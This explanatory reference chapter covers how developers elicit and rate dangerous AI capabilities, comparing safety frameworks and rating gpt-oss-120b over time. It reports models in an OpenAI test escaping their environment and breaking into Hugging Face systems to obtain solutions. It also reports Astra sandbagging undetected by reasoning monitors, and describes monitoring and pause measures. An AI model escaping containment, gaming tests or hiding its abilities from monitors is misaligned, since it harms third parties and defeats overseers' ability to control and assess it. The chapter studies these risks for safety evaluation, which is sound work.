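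Even so, some negative results are stronger than others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that testers may be able to justify their elicitation when the worry is misuse by people, provided the testers have better access than the attackers. For example, testers could fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished model. The result then supports a claim about what those attackers can do with the model for now, though testers lose much of their advantage if the developer releases the weights. When the worry is harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify a claim that they have.

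Planted abilities are most useful for exposing a bad search. Before relying on a negative result, testers can lock a similar ability behind a password in a copy of the model and have colleagues who don't know the password run the same search on it. If the colleagues miss the planted ability, the negative result on the original deserves little weight. If they find it, the search has passed a minimum test, and the testers can report its result along with the methods, the budget and the kind of lock it overcame.

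## How developers and regulators state what a model can do

Developers must decide which safeguards a new model needs, even though no search can prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. The leading companies base this decision on capability thresholds, which describe harmful things a model might do or help someone do. The developer commits to certain safeguards once a model may have reached a threshold.

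OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in real attacks. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

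High and Critical resemble steps on a readiness scale, except that missing evidence can lead to a higher rating instead of a lower one. Reviewers assign the lower readiness level when they lack evidence that a system does a wanted job dependably. A capability threshold depends on whether a model might do a harmful thing at all, and a cautious developer assumes that it can unless there is evidence otherwise. The programmer's tool could therefore get a low readiness level and still put the model at High.

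### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI applied this kind of caution to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before releasing it. Internal tests had shown large advances in coding and security work, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out the Critical level. From 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

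According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later with additional safeguards.

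For 25 days, then, OpenAI restricted a model because of an ability it had not yet confirmed.

Earlier that summer, OpenAI had made the opposite mistake. In July it disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's solutions. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had also used that low estimate to decide how closely to watch the model, so it lacked the monitoring that might have revealed the error.

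### The frameworks compared

OpenAI has two documents on these decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, moved away from fixed rules, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility its fundamental design principle. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on regular Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals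 and external review. It also separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models.

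| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Highest settings, best available scaffolding, a version that hardly ever refuses, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | 2025 policy: the methods of a realistic attacker, on a version without safety training | Scaffolding and other additions that people will probably use with the model | State-of-the-art methods that at least match those of likely misusers |
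| Safety margin | The company has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out | 2025 policy: a model needs no further safeguards only if it is "sufficiently far away" from the threshold | An alert threshold that should give warning before a model reaches the critical level | An allowance for later improvements and for weak elicitation |
| What triggers a new test | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an old one, or an unexpectedly large gain | 2025 policy: four times the effective training compute, or six months of better methods | A regular schedule, or signs of an exceptional gain | Trigger points fixed in advance, or reason to think the case for a model's safety no longer holds |
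| Released models | For its most capable models, a decision every six months on whether to update the report | Since 2026: Risk Reports every three to six months that cover models in use | A new assessment if a later version has meaningful new abilities | Monitoring, and an updated report every six months for the most capable model, with exceptions |

The quoted words in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. The policy's six-month trigger fits the programmer's discovery in September well because, under it, better methods were a reason to test again whether or not the company had trained a much stronger model.

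All four require testers to look for a model's best performance, which no readiness scale requires. In the 2026 document, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and the 2025 framework has almost the same sentence. The formula for *C* also implies that elicitation gives only a lower bound.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, when their purpose is to give an upper bound. OpenAI addresses this with the safety margin. It also runs automated tests on easier stand-ins for the dangerous task, on the reasoning that a low score can help rule out the ability to do the task itself, and a high score calls for closer study by experts. This is a reasonable way to work with a lower bound, but neither document specifies the size of the margin. An outsider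 who learns that a model scored 40% where 50% would cause concern therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would consider that close.

#### Models already on the market

The rules are weakest when people find a new ability in a model whose weights have not changed. OpenAI lists three reasons for not updating a six-monthly report: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first reason depends on what "capabilities" means. In the opening case, the company could truthfully say that it had not changed the model since March, although the best known score for finding flaws had risen from 11% to 64%.

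OpenAI gives further training, riskier uses or integrations in its own systems, and serious incidents as examples of changes that call for an update. A customer's new scaffolding doesn't clearly fit any of them. The Code covers this case better because it also lists developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests. OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation methods and reassessing its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company.

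In practice, developers mostly know about their own scaffolding. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, because it had built always-on agents called dots on the released model. A programmer outside the company who builds scaffolding for the model has no system card in which to report it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed how much these documents commit companies to, scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, because their frameworks start from a list of known dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A capability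 threshold, like a readiness level, therefore requires somebody to name the ability first. The scores measure written promises, not what the companies do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

### Testing with a stand-in for the misuser

Testers may be able to get an upper bound if they limit the claim to certain users and a certain period. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how, in four steps:

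1. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses that a model puts into the company's code each month.
2. It builds a test task that resembles the harmful one or includes easier parts of it.
3. It has a stand-in for the misuser get the best score it can.
4. It uses the result to estimate a limit on the real harm.

The bound comes from the third step, because the stand-in has to be at least as dangerous as the people it represents. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably individually more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The developer only needs to know that its team is better at elicitation than the expected attackers, not the highest score the weights could reach.

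This comparison holds on the day of the test. Afterwards, attackers get better methods, so Redwood recommends that developers forecast the improvement and repeat the test as methods advance. A simple version of the calculation shows when a developer can wait. Let *R* be the red team's score, *g* the expected gain per month, *T* the months until the developer can test again and respond, and *H* the score that calls for safeguards. Waiting is acceptable if

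*R* + *gT* < *H*.

Suppose the company in the opening case had used this rule in March, when its testers found 11% of the planted flaws, and had expected a gain of three points a month. It would have forecast 29% for September, far below its limit of 50%, and waited. The true figure was 64%. The forecast failed because the testers never tried a code editor with fifty attempts, though they could have. A team as inventive as the programmer would have seen 64% in March. Testing on a regular schedule therefore can't make up for testers who are less inventive than the users they stand in for.

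#### Why open weights are the hardest case

With a closed model, *T* ends when the developer runs the next test, because the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer can test again but cannot act on the result. *T* lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy, so if methods keep improving at a steady rate, the score will eventually pass *H*. In the example, a forecast of 29% in September would reach 50% seven months later.

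Redwood also doubts that a developer can build a red team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which is the group that improves an open model. It adds that a red team can keep pace with a lone attacker because both can read the same published research. That is enough for a closed model, but with an open model the developer would only learn of the danger once it had arrived. Developers can still try to anticipate later methods before release, as OpenAI did for one open-weight model by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks.

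#### A model that holds back

The argument also assumes that the model performs as well as it can in red-team tests. Redwood thought that the models of the time could not yet sandbag (deliberately underperform) in a targeted way, so prompting a version trained not to refuse would be enough to reveal what a model could do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag in tests without the monitors of its written reasoning detecting it. These were adversarial tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, and in general Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But Redwood's first piece of evidence against sandbagging, that models could not work out how to do it, no longer applies to Astra.

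Developers then need to fine-tune the model as well as prompt it, though fine-tuning has the limits found in the hidden-ability experiments. If a model underperforms on purpose, the fallback in OpenAI's 2025 framework is to use a conservative upper estimate of the score it would otherwise get.

### Ladders and gates

Whether an ability is dangerous also depends on what its user already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in 2026 by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the money, skills, materials and access the actor can use to reach it. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add others. A gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe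 it is.

Musheno wants testers to report how much closer a model brings an actor to being able to cause a particular harm. They would name the harm, the actor and the resources the actor already has, then identify the obstacle the model removes and those that remain. They would also report changes in speed, scale, reliability or secrecy, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

Two biology studies show why the remaining steps matter. In one, which Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing several stages of the work. Models could help with writing instructions, but the participants still lacked practical skill, so a single score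 for "biology" would hide the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

In the opening case, the September discovery might give a criminal group the last ability it needs if the group can exploit security flaws but is bad at finding them. It would be less useful to someone who couldn't find a buyer for either the flaw or the stolen data. The flaw-finding tool would have the same readiness level in both cases.

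The proposal has no unit for the distance between levels, so two teams could agree on all the facts and still disagree on how close an actor is to the threshold. The diagram also needs a date, because new scaffolding can add a level after release. Musheno therefore asks government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations, and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

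### Thresholds met on a forecast

Developers sometimes act before a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology, and its framework calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. Anthropic went further in November 2026 and declared a threshold met based on a forecast.

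Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of AI. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

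No readiness scale lets a developer claim a level based on a forecast. A contractor who expects a prototype to pass its flight test next spring can't claim level 7 today, however good the forecast is. Capability thresholds treat forecasts the opposite way because they guard against the opposite mistake. A readiness level that is too high leads someone to build a spacecraft around a part that doesn't work, whereas a developer who notices too late that a model has crossed a capability threshold leaves it without safeguards when it needs them.

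A little arithmetic shows how low the standard of proof for safeguards can be. Suppose safeguards cost *c*, and would prevent a loss *L* if the model has the dangerous ability. If *p* is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost when

*pL* > *c*.

With *c* at $5 million and *L* at $100 million, the safeguards pay for themselves once *p* exceeds 5%. In the earlier example of a search that found nothing, a method that missed the ability 5% of the time left a probability of about 2% that the model had it, so the company could do without the safeguards. A method that missed it half the time left 18%, so the company should add them. A buyer who needs the ability should not rely on the model in either case.

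Forecasts are harder to check than demonstrations. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the most likely reason was that AI was helping with the research. This supports Anthropic's forecast, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the forecast. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to sound confident about its future products, though misleading investors is illegal.

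"Threshold met" can also mislead readers about the models on sale. OpenAI's announcement on Astra was based on tests of that model, so a reader who knows of it might assume that Anthropic had seen a current Claude model do what the threshold describes. Anthropic avoided the misunderstanding by stating the basis for its decision.

### Can scheduled tests catch a sudden jump?

A safety margin works only if a model's ability grows by less than the margin between one test and the next. Critics doubt that developers can count on this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Stelling and colleagues also warn that abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, so they ask for safety margins and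 for safeguards specified in advance. The locked model whose score jumped after a long flat stretch is a small example of this unpredictability.

Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold low enough that a model should trigger it at least one round of tests before becoming dangerous. This works well when abilities grow steadily. To cover a sudden jump, the company would need to know in advance how large the jump could be, and past increases are a poor guide to that. Anthropic is willing to declare a threshold met early, but this helps only with jumps that somebody expects.

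More outside scrutiny could catch mistakes in a developer's reasoning. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request external reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers still assess a model at one point in time, so, like the developer, they have trouble accounting for abilities found later.

OpenAI now relies somewhat less on tests and more on monitoring. After the Hugging Face breach, Pachocki said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system raises a concern. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that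 the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal and not yet a practice, because each new level of ability brings complexity that engineers in those industries don't face.

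Monitoring handles jumps in ability better than more frequent tests do, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the ability. It works only where the developer runs the model, so it doesn't cover open-weight models run by others, and it depends on detectors that recognise harmful behaviour. OpenAI also still uses an estimate of ability to decide where to apply monitoring. Its rule for training and evaluations with tools covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a weaker model with an unnoticed dangerous ability could fall outside it.

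## One open-weight model rated at release and again later

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. OpenAI can't change the copies people have downloaded, so a higher score from one of those copies in 2026 can't come from a silent update. The model has about 117 billion weights, handles only text and fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents it as a model for reasoning, coding and using tools such as web search and Python.

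### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would then exceed existing models in biology and cybersecurity, and how much its abilities could improve with stronger elicitation. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, suitable data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

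The researchers then modified the model as an attacker might, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared program or system to find hidden text.

OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold, and of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, which gave it an advantage, so an open model that matched it was probably at least as capable.

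| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of 20% | About the same as the three open-weight models |
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to look up | One point above o3 | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
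| Professional-level security challenges | 3 points below o3 | Not clearly better than before fine-tuning |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% | 0% for every model |

The released model scored 0% on the written biology questions because it refused to answer them. A tester who took that score as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated the model.

On the security tests, removing refusals didn't help because the model had not refused them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers also tried training it on successful solutions and having it choose the best of several next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

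More attempts would add more. Wallace and colleagues fitted the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts to

100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for attempts that fail in similar ways. If *α* were 0.5, for example, 400 attempts would be worth only 20 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code on their own computer could afford that many, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

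The researchers admit they may have missed the model's best performance. Their training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws from real software, and their scaffolding was simple. They may also have overlooked whole areas of ability. They tested a near-final version of the weights, which they considered similar to the released version.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted about half of them. The review was narrow, since OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI also declined a reviewer's advice to run all the tests with scaffolding that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little extra gain. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share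 them.

### What others later got from the same weights

#### Competition programming

In October 2025, two months after the release, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reported a gold-medal score for the model on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, before the contest, so it is unlikely to have memorised the problems.

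The contest divides each problem into subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem. The researchers had the model write 5,000 programs for every subtask. To choose which to submit, their scaffolding ran the programs on 100 test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and had the model compare one program from each group with one from each of ten other groups. It then submitted programs from the groups that won most often.

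This scored 446.75 of 600 points. The score fell to 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask, and to 300.10 with 5,000 programs but a random choice among them. The gain therefore required both many programs and a good way of choosing among them.

#### An open problem in mathematics

Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955, starts by splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups. For each difference *k*, one takes a number from each group and counts the pairs that differ by *k*. The problem is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a share of *n*, when *n* is very large. Nobody knows the exact answer, but mathematicians can prove an upper bound by constructing a suitable split, and a computer can check the bound. Smaller bounds are better because they are closer to the exact answer.

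Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on this one problem (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 programs to search for a better split, and reinforcement learning favoured the most successful. A run cost about $500. In October 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues got a better bound without training (*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). Their software kept notes on common programming mistakes and successful ideas, and put the relevant ones in the prompt.

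| Method | gpt-oss-120b weights | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best result by people | Not used | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve, a search system using Google's Gemini models | Not used | 0.380924 |
| Search that reuses earlier solutions | Unchanged | 0.380945 |
| 25,600 separate attempts | Unchanged | 0.380906 |
| Training on the problem | Changed | 0.380876 |
| Search with written notes | Unchanged | 0.380862 |

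The released model probably already had the ability before the training. By January 2026, 25,600 separate attempts with the released weights had produced a better result than AlphaEvolve's, and the October result removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the training had taught the model something new. The methods' exact ranking is less certain because luck affects the best result of any search.

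Training mattered far more when Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the model write programs to speed up a calculation on graphics processors. On one type of processor, the best human program took 1,371 microseconds. The best of 25,600 attempts with the released weights took 5,390 microseconds, and after training the model produced a program that took 1,161. That last result is evidence about the retrained weights, and people may or may not be able to match it with the released ones.

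#### Security

The later evidence on security is more limited. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta coding model, includes gpt-oss-120b for comparison. Within ten tries, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges (27.5%) in Cybench, a public set of professional-level exercises, and none of the hardest ones. This score may understate what the model could do, because the testers noticed "soft refusals", in which it gave general advice instead of attempting the challenge. OpenAI had found no refusals in its own security tests, but it may have counted only outright refusals or used different prompts.

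In April 2026 the security company AISLE gave small models the code around flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports AISLE's claim that gpt-oss-120b worked out the full publicly described attack in a single run and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the ranking of models changed completely from task to task.

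*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people read too much into this. AISLE did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when given a large body of code. AISLE had already chosen the right section, which is a large part of the work.

### The ratings at both dates

No review team has published readiness levels for gpt-oss-120b, so the ratings below are this reference's own illustration. They use the nine levels from NASA's scale and four steps:

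1. State the function and what counts as success.
2. Identify the operational environment and a relevant environment.
3. Find the best demonstration published by the date of the rating.
4. Assign the highest level whose conditions it meets, and the lower of two levels if the evidence is unclear.

#### Competition programming, advertised at launch

OpenAI advertised the model's strength at programming contests, so success here means a gold-medal score at the olympiad within the limit of 50 submissions per problem. The operational environment is a live contest. A relevant environment must have new problems, the official grading programs and the contest's limits.

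At release, OpenAI reported that the model had a rating of 2622 on problems from Codeforces, a contest website, using the highest reasoning effort and a terminal. That is a very strong result, but it comes from a different contest than the olympiad and doesn't test the olympiad's limit on submissions, so it supports level 4, a demonstration in the laboratory. By October 2026, Samadi and colleagues had tested a complete system on olympiad problems with the official graders and limits, which supports level 6. Level 7 would require entering a live contest.

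A stricter assessor might give only level 5, because the researchers presented the subtasks as separate problems, while contestants see them together. Another assessor might define success as solving hard Codeforces problems and give level 6 on both dates. The rise from 4 to 6 therefore depends on a requirement that OpenAI did not set.

#### Finding security flaws, tested but not advertised

Success here means that the model finds an exploitable flaw in real software without being told where to look. The operational environment is software in use, and a relevant environment is a complete program or a realistic network.

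In August 2025 the model could solve some professional challenges but failed on every simulated network, so its rating could be no higher than level 4. One could argue for level 3, because every challenge is known to contain a planted solution. By October 2026 the model had analysed real OpenBSD code, but only a section that someone had chosen because it contained a flaw, so the rating stays at 4.

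An assessor who defines the function as explaining a flaw in a given piece of code would raise the rating to 5, since the code was real. That definition would suit a company that uses other software to pick out suspicious sections. The choice matters little to someone worried about misuse, since neither level is an upper limit on what the model can do. None of the later security results combined better scaffolding with OpenAI's training to reduce refusals.

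#### Improving mathematical bounds, found later

Success here means proving a better bound than the published record on an open problem. The open problem is the operational environment, because no more realistic version exists to try next.

At release the function had no level, since nobody had reported trying it with this model. AlphaEvolve had already shown that language models could do this, but a level 3 assigned on that basis would rate the general technique. It wouldn't carry over to gpt-oss-120b, under the rule that maturity is not inherited. An assessor could also argue that improving a bound by writing a program is not a new function, because OpenAI had advertised mathematics and coding. The function would then have had a level at release, perhaps 4 for the model's results on competition mathematics.

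By October 2026 two teams had improved the record on a real open problem, which supports level 7. Both used research prototypes, and neither succeeded every time. On a related problem, the best result with gpt-oss-120b was 0.960784, which fell just short of the record of 0.9610. An assessor who cares only about the Erdős bound could still argue for level 9, because the system did its real job and anyone can check the answer.

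| Function | August 2025 | October 2026 | Other defensible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the programming olympiad | 4 | 6 | 5 in 2026, or 6 at both dates with an easier requirement |
| Finding exploitable flaws in real software | 4 | 4 | 3 in 2025, or 5 in 2026 for explaining flaws in chosen code |
| Improving a bound on an open mathematical problem | None | 7 | 3 or 4 in 2025, 9 in 2026 |

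### Four ways to record the result

Suppose in August 2025 a company wanted to buy a system for solving contest problems, and a safety reviewer had to advise whether to publish the weights. The table compares what each of them would have learned from four kinds of record.

| Record | The buyer | The safety reviewer | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for the model | Level 4, for no particular job | Level 4, which could look reassuringly immature | Almost none |
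| A level for each configuration and function | Level 4 for contests, with a terminal and high reasoning effort | Level 4 for security; nothing about open mathematical problems | A review for every combination |
| The same, with a date, a record of elicitation and an expiry date | Also that nobody had tried thousands of attempts | Also which methods OpenAI had and had not tried | New tests at each expiry date, or sooner |
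| Scores over time with a margin, and no levels | A rating of 2622, without a verdict on readiness | 3 points below o3 on professional challenges, 0% on networks, and an allowance for better methods | The same tests for years, and replacements for leaked ones |

#### One level for the model

Someone has to decide how to combine the functions' ratings into one level. If the lowest-rated function sets the level, gpt-oss-120b is at 4 on both dates, and neither the gold-medal score nor the mathematical record affects it. If the highest-rated function sets it, the model is at 7 in 2026, and a buyer might think it nearly ready for any job. This record takes little work to maintain, mainly because it contains little information.

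#### A level for each configuration and function

Separate levels solve that problem but need precise descriptions. In a forum post, *Test GPT-OSS-120B on livecodebench*, a user who ran the model locally scored 61% on a coding test, compared with a published score of 87.8%. The user had tried to copy the published settings, and oddly did better with medium reasoning effort than with high. These results could be due to the software that runs the model or the format of the prompts, which OpenAI warns is critical for good results. With open weights, a buyer knows exactly which weights a rating refers to but may still be unable to reproduce the configuration that was rated.

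Too many separate ratings can also make noise look like real differences. The Princeton leaderboard page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* lists results for two agents on the same test of reproducing published research. One scored 11.11% and the other 8.89%, a difference of one task in 45. The runs cost only $4.21 and $2.79, but a team rating three functions in four configurations would have 12 ratings to review. The staff time for that would cost far more than the runs.

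#### Adding a date, a record of elicitation and an expiry date

For security, a fuller entry at release might have read as follows:

- *Function and level:* finding exploitable flaws in real software, level 4, August 2025.
- *Tried:* training against refusals, reinforcement learning on 264 exercises, web browsing, simple scaffolding, and scores based on up to 12 attempts.
- *Not tried:* scaffolding that divides the work among several agents, and training on previously unknown flaws.
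- *Expires:* February 2026, or when somebody publishes a clearly better method.

A reviewer could have used the third line to ask for more tests before the release, which was the last chance to act on the results. The record should also separate refusals from failures. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, and warned that the score is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

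A six-month expiry date alone would have come too late for competition programming, where the better method appeared after two months. It also wouldn't have prompted anyone to test open mathematical problems, because they had no entry. The re-test triggers in developers' safety policies likewise don't prompt tests of abilities that nobody has named.

Repeating a test costs much less than repeating the elicitation. Kassianik and colleagues spent about $30 to $95 in model fees on each full run of Cybench with models that attempted most of the challenges. A new search on one mathematical problem costs about $500 with training. Repeating OpenAI's fine-tuning could cost a million dollars or more if the team spent the assumed attacker's whole budget. A team could therefore rerun its tests every month, but would have to save the fine-tuning for when it had good reason to expect a different result.

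#### Scores over time with a margin

Scores show changes that readiness levels hide. The olympiad score rises from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, and a buyer can decide whether the extra points justify the cost. At $0.60 per million output tokens, the price on the Princeton leaderboard, 5,000 programs of 50,000 tokens each would cost $150 per subtask, not counting the comparisons. But a buyer who doesn't know the contest still needs someone to explain whether 446.75 is good enough.

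The margin matters more to a safety reviewer than the score. OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts is a starting point. A reviewer worried about attackers who would try that many times should treat the model as able to solve 75% of the professional challenges, but can't tell whether 75% is too high without a published threshold. No margin on the security score would have covered the mathematical result.

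Scores relative to other models can also go out of date, even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b relied partly on existing open-weight models being about as capable in biology. In security, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap between open-weight and leading closed models had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. By July 2026 the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of Cybench on a budget of $2.10 per attempt, so an attacker would have had little reason to choose gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of small advances could eventually bring open models to the High threshold.
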